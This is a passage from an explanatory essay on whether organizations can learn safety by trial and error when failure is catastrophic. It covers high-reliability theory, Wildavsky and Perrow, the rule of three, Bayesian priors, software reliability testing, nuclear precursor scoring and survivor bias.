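# Can organizations learn safety by trial and error when the worst failure is catastrophic?

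## How organizations learn from failure, and why catastrophe is a special case

Organizational learning is the process by which companies, public agencies, armies and hospitals change their practices in response to experience. They learn much of what they know about safety through trial and error, in which they operate a system, see what fails, correct it and carry on. This can take a long time. Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that in the mid-1930s American air traffic controllers tracked aircraft with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, had no direct radio link to pilots, and telephoned from one control center to the next. Radar and computers came later, and air traffic control took decades to reach its present standard of safety.

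Trial and error works only if someone survives the error to apply the correction and is still allowed to try again. A restaurant can take a bad dish off the menu, but the operator of a nuclear power station cannot learn to prevent meltdowns by letting them happen. The organizations that most need to understand their worst failure therefore cannot risk experiencing it, and have to learn about it in other ways. Sociologists, political scientists and engineers have argued since the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 about whether those other ways are good enough, and the argument has recently resumed over AI systems.

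### Incidents, near misses, precursors and catastrophes

An incident is any unwanted event in operation, whether or not it does harm, such as a driver scraping a gatepost while reversing. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because a remaining safeguard held, such as a driver running a red light when the crossing happens to be empty. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident, as when one of a car's two brake circuits leaks dry and only the other can stop the car. A catastrophic failure is so large or irreversible that those who suffer it cannot use its lesson, as when both circuits fail on a mountain road and the car goes over the edge, killing everyone in it.

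These categories overlap (a near miss is also an incident), and usage varies. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a review of learning tools for health care, counts as an incident any unplanned and undesired event that gets in the way of a task, from minor to catastrophic. More importantly, two of the terms depend on a theory of how accidents happen. People can recognize a precursor only if they already know how it could lead to an accident, so a driver who has never heard of brake circuits wouldn't recognize the leak as one. Calling the red light a near miss is likewise a claim about what would have happened if somebody had been on the crossing.

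Whether a failure is catastrophic also depends on who is learning from it. People killed in a car crash learn nothing from it, but the manufacturer and other drivers may learn a lot. This learning from what happened to others, called vicarious learning, means that a failure can destroy one organization and still make its industry safer. The hard cases are failures that destroy the whole industry or leave no one outside to learn from them.

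### The organizations that were not supposed to work

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, set out to study organizations that should have had disasters but had not. According to Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project*, they were struck by the paradox that some high-hazard organizations were doing far better than anyone expected. They chose the air traffic control system of the Federal Aviation Administration, the power operations of the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, and peacetime flight operations on two nuclear aircraft carriers, the USS *Enterprise* and the USS *Carl Vinson*. By Bourrier's account, the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was added later, but Roberts remembers it as one of the original three. The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard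 the *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organizations concluded that they faced the same difficulties. After that, the researchers mostly interviewed people and watched them do their jobs.

High-reliability theory grew out of this fieldwork. It is the view that some organizations run hazardous technology almost without accidents because of how they are organized, and that others can do the same. The founders were more cautious about giving advice than many who later adopted their ideas. Rochlin disliked the label "high reliability organization" because it suggested that an organization had met a fixed standard, and he thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

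In 1993, Rochlin also listed the features that distinguish these organizations, and Roberts reproduces the list. Such an organization must stay safe to be allowed to keep operating. It must also deliver the service the public expects, and it cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity. It is therefore reluctant to learn about its primary task by ordinary trial and error, "for fear that the first error will be the last trial," a point Rochlin credits to a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini.

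In that phrase, "last" can mean that the people and equipment are physically gone, but the Berkeley group used it at least as much in a political sense. Bourrier reports that the group had in mind errors damaging enough to end the whole industry, and she insists that an organization originally belonged to the category only if society imposed on it a norm of operating without failure. A reactor accident that closes every plant in the country is a last trial for the operators, even though the country survives and foreign utilities can learn from the report.

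The reluctance to improve by trial and error is also limited to the primary task, which La Porte and Consolini's readers usually call core operations. An air traffic control center can try out a new training course and drop it if it fails, but it will not experiment with how close together two airliners can fly.

The label "high reliability organization" has since spread far beyond its origins. Hospitals in particular have adopted it, and *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of studies on the results. But a hospital that gives a patient the wrong drug normally stays open and can learn from its record of the error. Even if the principles work in hospitals, that would be little evidence that they work in organizations that might not survive their worst failure.

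### What takes the place of the disaster

If an organization will not learn from the worst failure, it needs other ways to learn. In the volume that Roberts's chapter introduces, Peter Madsen identifies four ways high-hazard organizations learn, which are from their own experience, the experience of other organizations, near misses and simulation. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who compared the rival theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found similar ideas in the high-reliability literature. According to the essay *High reliability organizations*, his list of that literature's claims includes learning from earlier accidents and near misses, and making better use of simulation and imagined failures.

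These techniques rest on a habit of mind that Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, and his co-author Kathleen Sutcliffe call preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a small anomaly as possible evidence of something wrong with the whole system, rather than dismissing it as familiar and harmless. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of these ideas, describes people who worry chronically that their work already contains errors of analysis, and who assume that each day will be a bad day. It adds that this is hard to keep up. That is understandable, because the better the organization does, the fewer problems staff see to keep them worried.

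Organizations can also learn about failure through stories. PSNet's *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, reports Weick's argument that storytelling lets staff learn about their system, the errors it can produce and how to handle them. Stories are easy to repeat, so they can readily pass on what happened in an accident to people who were not there.

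Other practices keep mistakes small enough to survive. On the carriers, a second crew member watches what the first one does. Air traffic control goes further, which is why the engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-authors think the Berkeley group misdescribed it. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, they point out that its designers divided the airspace into sectors that hardly interact, limited the handoffs between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller's mistake to be corrected before it endangers anyone. Carriers in peacetime have similar slack, since a pilot can usually wait or divert. If this is correct, the case studies show that controllers still make mistakes, but in a system where a mistake usually requires only a change of course, so they can continue to learn by ordinary trial and error without the errors becoming catastrophic.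 An organization without that slack may copy their vigilance and still not be as safe.

Another difficulty with treating these organizations as proof that the substitutes suffice is that researchers studied them late in their development. Roberts says that in every case the observed performance had taken many years to achieve, and that the project concentrated on current functioning because its members knew little of past practice. The studies are therefore much better evidence of how an organization keeps a good record than of how it achieved one, and we can't tell from them how much of the learning along the way came from real crashes. Roberts also concedes that most research in the field picks organizations because they already look reliable, which leaves no failures to compare them with. She retells an apocryphal story about an American gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. One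 member stood to the side with his fist clenched each time the gun fired, and nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that he was holding the horses. Some of the practices that observers admire in reliable organizations may likewise no longer serve a purpose.

### Wildavsky's case for making mistakes

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, forcefully defended trial and error in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated April 1, 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident. He attacked the demand that nobody start anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm, arguing that there is no learning without error. In his account, science advances by rejecting hypotheses, and democracy by voting officials out. The first models of any machine are unreliable and improve as people use them and find the faults, so the steam engine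 would never have passed a test of prior safety. Fewer trials therefore mean fewer mistakes to learn from and more errors left uncorrected. He compared the refusal of risk to a parody of a gangster film in which the boss warns Louie that "your first mistake will be your last." Twelve years later, La Porte and Consolini used nearly the same line as a serious description of an aircraft carrier.

Wildavsky expanded the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and coming out better prepared. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of the book, explains Wildavsky's central principle, a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that the stability of a whole depends on its parts taking risks. For example, firms fail and the economy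 adapts. If every part is protected, the whole loses its capacity to deal with anything new. Wildavsky therefore argued that society should sample the unknown "in small doses" to maintain its ability to cope.

One argument for resilience is that it requires less foresight than anticipation does. In an Econlib article on risk, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky list what people must know for anticipation to succeed: what the harm will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will prevent it without making things worse. People seldom know all of that. Resilience does require wealth, skill and spare capacity, but these can be used on problems that nobody foresaw.

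Wildavsky accepted that trial and error is sometimes the wrong approach. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that where the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. *Searching for Safety* allows for anticipation when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. When only one of those conditions holds, Wildavsky still prefers more resilience and less anticipation. In his 1979 letter, he expressly declined to make an exception for nuclear power.

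The Berkeley group was studying people who ran that kind of technology, and Bourrier says it was reluctant to follow Wildavsky. Much of the disagreement comes from the level each side was looking at. Wildavsky took the point of view of society, which can lose one utility and learn from its failure. The staff of Diablo Canyon and the people living downwind had every reason not to want their plant to be the one that failed. Taking risks in small doses also requires a technology that permits it. If one failure can destroy the whole system, sacrificing a part cannot stabilize the rest, and the rule gives no guidance. Short makes the related point that backup systems and competing firms divide risk only as long as one can fail without bringing down the others.

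Another of Short's objections concerns Wildavsky's best evidence. Wildavsky reasoned that since society grows safer even as new hazards keep arriving, the new things that bring those hazards must on balance be making it safer. Short replies that researchers discovered many of those hazards by monitoring public health, and that governments that anticipated trouble paid for some of the monitoring. Trial and error therefore cannot explain all of the improvement.

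Still, Wildavsky raised a problem that the Berkeley group's case studies do not resolve. "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left," he wrote in the letter. An organization that forgoes errors in its core work has to trust its models of how the system fails, and it gets few chances to find out that they are wrong. He also predicted that heavy spending on prevention would make surprises rarer but worse, because it would concentrate risk in a few large organizations and use up the resources needed for recovery. The letter offers no data for this conjecture, but high-reliability theorists need to address it because, if it is correct, danger can grow during a long quiet period.

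### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic than either. His normal accident theory, which he developed after Three Mile Island and published in 1984, says that systems both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents whatever their managers do. A system is complex when its parts interact in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled when a disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone has time to understand it and step in. Several small failures, each harmless alone, can then combine in a way nobody foresaw. This limits how much an organization can learn from any one accident. If a plant has 100 parts that can fail, and an accident requires three of them to fail together, there are 161,700 possible trios, and each accident reveals one. Making one of the failed parts perfect would rule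 out every trio that contains it, which is 3 percent of the total. But the next accident will almost certainly involve a different trio, and the repair may itself add parts and connections, as Perrow thought added safety devices often do.

Sagan's book turned the two schools into opponents, with high-reliability theory as the optimistic one. La Porte denied that they were in competition and saw his group's work as continuing Perrow's. Perrow disagreed, and suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the people they studied. Leveson and colleagues criticize both schools. Perrow classed whole industries as complex or tightly coupled without examining particular designs, and his scheme predicts accident rates poorly. Commercial aviation, which he placed among the dangerous systems, has very few accidents, while oil refineries, which he placed among the safer ones, have many.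 Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled a system was from how often it failed. These problems undermine his ranking of industries but not the point about combinations, which holds for any system whose parts interact in ways its operators cannot follow.

### What the evidence has to settle

Cases alone will not settle which of these positions is right. Leveson and colleagues remark that readers can see Sagan's collection of near accidents with nuclear weapons as a history of luck or of defenses that held. It is more useful to break the dispute into questions that evidence can help answer.

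Wildavsky worried that fewer trials leave more errors undiscovered. High-reliability theorists answer that near misses, small incidents and simulators make up for the missing trials. That depends on how often such events occur and whether they resemble the disaster. If Perrow is right that disasters come from combinations of failures, an organization could study many small failures and never see the combination that leads to disaster.

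Organizations may draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, because an engineer can honestly report either that harm almost happened or that no harm occurred. The British sociologist Barry Turner proposed in the 1970s that disasters have an incubation period, during which warning signs accumulate while the organization believes itself safe. *It's time to step it up*, an article on safety investigations in health care, reports that investigators afterwards find early warnings that people ignored or missed. Turner's account is troubling for anyone who hopes to learn from such warnings instead of from disasters, since the warnings were present in the cases he studied.

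Lessons from failure also have to reach the people who make decisions, and the person who notices a leaking valve rarely sets the maintenance budget. High-reliability theorists want emergency decisions to pass to whoever knows most, regardless of rank, but decisions about schedules, staffing and whether to keep operating usually stay at the top. The essay *High reliability organizations* calls it "a pre-catastrophe situation" when middle managers learn that bringing up bad news is unwelcome. Lessons can also fail to pass between organizations, since a company may have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet about an alarming near miss, leaving competitors that run the same equipment unwarned.

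## Statistical argument: how little a clean record proves

An organization's record of never having had its worst failure is evidence that it is safe, but not proof, as such organizations often claim. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how many chances the failure has had to happen.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial, such as a flight, an operation or a product release, carries the same chance p of catastrophe, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance of getting through n trials safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that would produce n safe trials in a row only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

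This is the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read reports of procedures with no complications, and said it holds for more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out death rates above about 3 percent, but not a rate of 2 percent.

Suppose a developer has made 150 releases of a product and none has caused a catastrophe. The upper limit on the risk is 3/150, or 2 percent per release. If the true risk were 1 percent, the chance of a clean record would be 0.99^150, or about 22 percent. So if 100 developers each ran that risk through 150 releases, about 22 would have clean records despite being no safer than the rest. Each would have a 78 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in its next 150 releases. To bring the limit down to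 one in 10,000, a developer would need 30,000 clean releases.

The 2 percent is a ceiling, and the true risk could be zero. Treating the ceiling as the actual risk can be far too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule because this pessimism compounds when analysts combine probabilities. If a machine can fail in ten ways and has run 300 times without failing, the ceiling for each way is 1 percent, and the ten ceilings add up to 10 percent. But the same 300 runs put the ceiling for all ten together at 1 percent.

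### How much the starting belief matters

The rule of three shows how high a risk would have to be to make a clean record surprising. It does not give the probability that the risk is below 2 percent, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the first trial. Bayesian statistics explicitly includes that starting belief, called the prior, in the calculation.

The simplest prior is uniform, with every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of a clean record given that p. The probability that the next release fails is the average of p under these weights, which is 1/(n + 2). After 150 clean releases, that is 1/152, or about 0.66 percent.

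Under the uniform prior, a 90 percent risk of catastrophe is as likely as a 0.1 percent risk, which few people believe. A more general family of priors starts with an average risk of 1/(m + 1), which becomes 1/(n + m + 1) after n clean trials. The uniform prior is the case m = 1. The table applies three of these priors to the invented developer.

| Starting belief | Average risk before any release | After 150 clean releases |
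|---|---|---|
| Uniform (m = 1) | 50% | 0.66% |
| Worried (m = 9) | 10% | 0.63% |
| Confident (m = 999) | 0.1% | 0.087% |

The clean record greatly lowers the worried observer's estimate of the risk but barely changes the confident observer's, and the two estimates still differ by a factor of seven. The confident observer's prior is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 998 clean releases, so most of that confidence comes from the prior rather than from observed releases.

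Choosing a neutral prior doesn't solve this, because there are several and they give different results. The Jeffreys prior, another standard one, gives 0.33 percent for the same record, half the figure from the uniform prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites this difference as one reason to put real knowledge into the prior, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative." That is good advice when the knowledge exists and someone can check it. But the people who know most about a system are usually those who built it, and they may have strong reasons to want it released.

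### Testing software to destruction takes too long

Testing seems to offer a large n without putting anyone at risk. Two papers published in 1993 examine the limits of testing for software whose failure would kill people. Aviation authorities want such systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This standard is less strict than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

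Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running a single copy would typically wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say that cost rarely allows more than ten copies. Even after such a wait, one failure would give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

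Programmers fix the faults they find and keep testing, and statisticians use models based on the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first, removing bugs had cut the failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent in six steps. Projecting this trend forward, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

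Testers find the most frequent faults first. A fault that occurs every hour soon turns up in testing, but one that occurs every thousand years almost never does, so each fix takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Wildavsky's picture of machines improving as people use them and find the faults holds for the early, frequent faults, but the rare ones may go unfound for the machine's whole life.

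Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failing should give it a 50 percent chance of running another t hours without failing. An observer would therefore have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to believe that it will probably last another billion, unless they already had strong grounds for believing so.

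Both papers claim that nobody can establish very high software reliability in advance by testing, not that such reliability is impossible. The Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The papers' claim applies mainly to extreme requirements and to programs that run continuously. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, 16 days of testing could show that a program that receives one input a month meets the same requirement, if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although not in every case. British nuclear guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, avoid the problem by ruling out any assumption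 that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, checking that rate takes about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which is expensive but possible.

### When the system changes

All of these calculations assume repeated trials of one unchanging system. An organization that learns by trial and error changes its system after every error, so with each correction, less of its record applies to the system it now operates.

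Most models of improving software assume that repairs work, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a single repair can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They argue that the only way to be confident this hasn't happened is to run the new version for a long time and see no failure from the repair. They report that in some large, old programs, each further fix has become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

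How much a clean record still proves after a change depends on how well engineers understand the change. If they replace one weak part and know how it interacts with everything else, they can test the new part separately and keep most of their confidence in the whole. Mechanical engineers often work this way, although even they can reinforce one beam and shift the strain to another that cannot bear it. Software is harder because its parts interact in less obvious ways. Using an unchanged program in a new setting can also weaken the record, since different users make different demands on it.

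An organization could argue instead that its methods have a good record, even if each product is new. Littlewood and Strigini apply the uniform prior to this argument and find that after n successful products, the chance that the next one also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A firm with ten successes should therefore expect a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh product falls short, which is far too high if falling short could be catastrophic. They think even this estimate is probably optimistic, since it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure resemblance for software. The invented developer has the same problem. If only its last 30 releases use the current design, they put the ceiling at about 10 percent. Counting all 150 assumes that the older releases were risky in the same way.

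### What near misses can add

High-reliability theorists would object that nobody learns only from the absence of disaster. Near misses are much more common, and in principle they allow an organization to split one very small number into two larger ones:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor escalates

A hypothetical plant has had 20 near misses in ten years, none of which escalated. It can estimate its rate of near misses fairly well. The best guess is two a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1. The chance that a near miss escalates, e, is much less certain. Solving (1 − e)²⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

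Multiplying two near misses a year by 14 percent gives a ceiling of 0.28 catastrophes a year. Applying the rule of three to the ten clean years alone gives 0.3, so the plant has learned almost nothing new about the rate of catastrophe by counting near misses. However many near misses there were, the only evidence about escalation is that none of them became a catastrophe, and the record of ten clean years already included that.

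Near misses are useful because they show which safeguard the plant was relying on, so its operators can test that safeguard separately. Suppose that in all 20 cases a relief valve opened and ended a pressure surge. If technicians open the valve 3,000 times on a test bench and it never sticks, the ceiling on its failure rate is 0.1 percent, and the ceiling on catastrophe falls to one in 500 years. This improvement comes from the bench tests, so it depends on the valve behaving the same way in a real emergency. If the corrosion that causes the pressure surges also jams the valve, the tests won't show how often it fails when needed. The improvement also depends on staff recognizing near misses, and on small and large failures sharing causes.

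### How American regulators score nuclear precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies this method to a whole industry through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. A 1978 review of nuclear risk assessment had recommended something similar, and the agency set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The program's main aim was to track the risk from all operating plants together rather than grade each one.

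Analysts begin with the reports that plants must file when something goes wrong. Staff first discard events with little bearing on safety, such as the failure of a component that leaves its backups intact. For the rest, analysts use a risk model of the plant to identify accident sequences in which the failures that occurred, combined with further failures, would lead to severe damage to the reactor core (NRC, 1999). They then calculate the chance that enough of the remaining equipment would have failed too. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. If equipment was out of order for a period, analysts calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage.

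In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply. It shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and backup feedwater pumps started. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the event a score of four in a million.

Very few events score highly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* counts 63,005 events and conditions processed for the years 1969 to 2005. Only 262 scored above one in a million, 26 above one in a thousand, and three above one in ten, one of them a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The 2015–2024 total of 74 precursors was the lowest for any ten-year period in the program's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk.

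These scores are much more informative than a count of near misses, but only if the analysts' model is right. The analysts have to assume that the model includes the path the accident would have taken, that they know how often each remaining pump and valve fails, and that they have allowed for anything that could disable several at once, such as a flood that reaches every backup generator. An event on a path missing from the model could receive a score near zero. Hunter reports that no new component failure modes or mechanisms were found in the latest ten years. This is somewhat reassuring, but staff judge the events with the same models that the events might have shown to be incomplete.

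Hunter also takes the absence of any rising trend as a sign that the industry's risk management and the agency's oversight are working. That inference is reasonable for precursors in general, but the two that accounted for most of the risk are too few to support it. Two events in a decade are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one every 40 years to seven every ten years, so the rate of the most serious precursors could double without a statistical test detecting the change.

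Scores are also a poor guide to which events are most worth studying. In May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar mistakenly closed a valve, disabling one of two systems for removing heat from the reactor while the other was out for maintenance. The operator reopened it four minutes later. Inspectors rated the mistake as having very low safety significance, so the event did not count as a precursor. The four minutes added very little risk, but anyone trying to prevent a similar mistake would still want to know why a trained operator made it.

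### Events nobody has seen

A missing path in a risk model is one example of a general problem, how to estimate the probability of events that have never appeared in the data. Statisticians call the total probability of all such events the missing mass. While working on German ciphers during the Second World War, I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, using the share of observations that belong to kinds seen exactly once. If an organization has recorded 200 incidents and ten were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 5 percent.

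The method works well when there are many kinds of rare event. In the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the record of a workshop, Alon Orlitsky described using it to predict terrorist attacks in cities that had seen few or none the year before. His data covered more than 50,000 attacks in some 12,000 cities, and the predictions matched what happened fairly well. He considered nuclear war impossible to predict because it either happens or does not, so there is no large family of similar events to learn from.

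Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator of the probability of unobserved events works in every case. For any estimator, there is some pattern of probabilities for which its estimates keep missing by more than a fixed percentage, however much data it gets. The proof constructs pairs of worlds that produce exactly the same observations but differ in the probability of what nobody has observed.

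A simpler example of theirs shows how this happens. Suppose that something other than the usual outcome occurs once in 10,000 trials in one world and once in a million in another. Someone who watches 100 trials will almost certainly see only the usual outcome in either world (a 99 percent chance in the first and 99.99 percent in the second). The records would then be identical, though the risks differ by a factor of 100. The observer can still use the rule of three to say that the risk is probably below 3 percent, but can't tell which world produced the record. If the unusual outcome is the end of an industry, that hundredfold difference may determine whether to continue.

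The theorem rules out learning from counts alone, without assumptions about how the probabilities are arranged. Mossel and Ohannessian show that observers can estimate the missing mass if they know that the probabilities follow a certain mathematical form, such as falling by a constant ratio from each outcome to the next. David Aldous similarly remarked at the workshop that Orlitsky's methods ignored the structure of the data, such as what makes one city more likely than another to suffer an attack. For catastrophes, engineers have to find that structure in how the system works.

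### Records kept by survivors

A clean record may also be biased if the catastrophe would have killed the people keeping it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people will underestimate such risks because they can only look back on a past they survived. Suppose a volcanic eruption large enough to threaten humanity has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, and 5 percent have one that humans survive. Among the histories in which humans still exist, the share with an eruption is therefore 5/55, or 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that survivors will underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so they place no confidence in historical estimates for events that would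 certainly have killed everyone. They would still trust other evidence, such as surveys of the asteroids now near Earth.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this argument considers only one of two effects. Survivors on a dangerous planet would see fewer eruptions than the true rate would predict, but a dangerous planet is also unlikely to have survivors. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency in a long record remains a good guide to the true rate.

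Suppose the risk of an eruption is 1/2 per period on one planet and 1/11 on another, and people have a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Among planets with survivors, a record of one eruption in 11 periods is about four times as common on the dangerous kind, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But people have a 39 percent chance of lasting 11 periods on the safer planet and only a 0.14 percent chance on the dangerous one, so survival is about 280 times as likely on the safer planet. This difference outweighs the first effect, and together the evidence favors the lower risk by about 72 to 1.

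*Against Anthropic Shadow* also defends the straightforward use of historical frequencies, while *A Pin and a Balloon* holds that survival bias may hide the true rate of natural catastrophes. Thomas admits that one step in his argument will remain controversial, because philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. His argument still seems stronger, because people know they have survived and have no good reason to ignore it. But it removes only the extra bias from survival, and a short clean record is still weak evidence for the ordinary reasons, whether or not the catastrophe would have been fatal.

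The more familiar kind of survivor bias matters more for organizations. Thomas compares a researcher who seeks out centenarians with one who picks people at random when they are young and finds that they all live to 100. Only the second learns anything about what keeps people alive. Roberts conceded that in most studies of high-reliability organizations, researchers chose the organizations because they already looked reliable. That is closer to what the first researcher does.

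### What engineers know besides the count

Engineers who use these methods know their limits and would say that nobody sensible relies on counting alone. They know why a bridge stands, so they don't need to watch thousands of identical bridges to see how many fall. They can also make it strong enough for far more traffic than it will carry. Littlewood and Strigini accept this for much of conventional engineering, where strain increases predictably with load. They doubt that it applies to software, which can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next without anything like strain to cause the failure.

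Combining independent safeguards is another way to reduce the testing needed. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, independently of each other, both fail together once in a million. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the figure for each safeguard, while testing the pair together would take about 3 million. But if just 1 percent of the first safeguard's failures have a cause that also disables the second, the joint risk is about 11 times higher. Experiments with separately written programs for the same task found more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard to handle, so different teams get the same ones wrong. Butler and Finelli add that for extremely rare failures, no feasible experiment could show that two programs fail independently. Independence is more plausible when the safeguards work on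 different principles, such as a computer and a mechanical valve.

Conservative Bayesian methods start from a claim that experts can defend and assume the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) formalizes this approach. If an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the worst case is that there is a 1 percent chance it always fails. The overall chance of failure on a given demand could then be as high as about 1 percent, almost all of it from the expert's doubt.

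A clean record helps a great deal here, because it removes the worst of that doubt. If experts had good reason, before the invented developer's first release, to be 90 percent sure that the design could not cause a catastrophe at all, 150 clean releases would bring the chance of catastrophe at the next one down to at most 0.026 percent. That limit holds even if the other 10 percent of belief is placed on whatever level of risk makes the forecast worst. If the experts were only 50 percent sure, the limit would be 0.18 percent. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* develops this kind of reasoning and notes that the results can be excessively conservative.

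These numbers are much better than the rule of three gives, but the 90 percent must come from something other than the clean record, or the developer is counting the same evidence twice. It could come from a proof that covers a small program, or from inspection of a design simple enough to understand completely. The reply is therefore strongest for a system like a reactor's emergency shutdown, which has one well-defined job, stays separate from the equipment it protects, and can be tested realistically thousands of times in the form in which it will operate. It is much weaker for a complex system that its builders replace every few months, whose worst failures they can't describe in advance, and whose safeguards may share its faults. Their best evidence may then be the clean record of the current version, which has a small n.

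## Models of organizational learning: how experience can teach the wrong lesson

Organizations mostly repeat what has worked and change what has not, rather than using the rule of three to interpret a clean record as a careful statistician would. Since the 1980s, organization theorists have built models in which this habit makes people more confident while the danger stays the same or grows.

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of earlier research, sets out the basic model. Organizations act mainly through routines, which include rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. Staff match a routine to a situation instead of calculating the consequences each time. They become more likely to reuse a routine that meets its target and less likely to reuse one that misses. They also distinguish much more sharply between success and failure than between a narrow success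 and a comfortable one.

This works well when feedback is quick and frequent. Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that the labor cost of an airframe fell as a factory built more of them, roughly following

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

where C₁ is the cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is the cost of the nth, and a measures how fast the factory learns. If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by about 20 percent. A factory that needs 100,000 hours for its first airframe then needs about 80,000 for the second and 64,000 for the fourth. Managers can learn this way because every airframe gives them another measurement of cost. A safe flight gives them almost no measurement of how close the airplane came to crashing.

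### Taking credit for good luck

Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. This happens easily when results depend little on what anyone does. In very good times, or when targets are low, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so people credit their success to whichever routine they were using. Avoiding catastrophe is a low target in this sense, because most organizations meet it in most years however they behave.

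A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year still has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, so its managers will probably conclude that their methods work. Managers of a much safer plant will probably conclude the same, correctly but with hardly better evidence.

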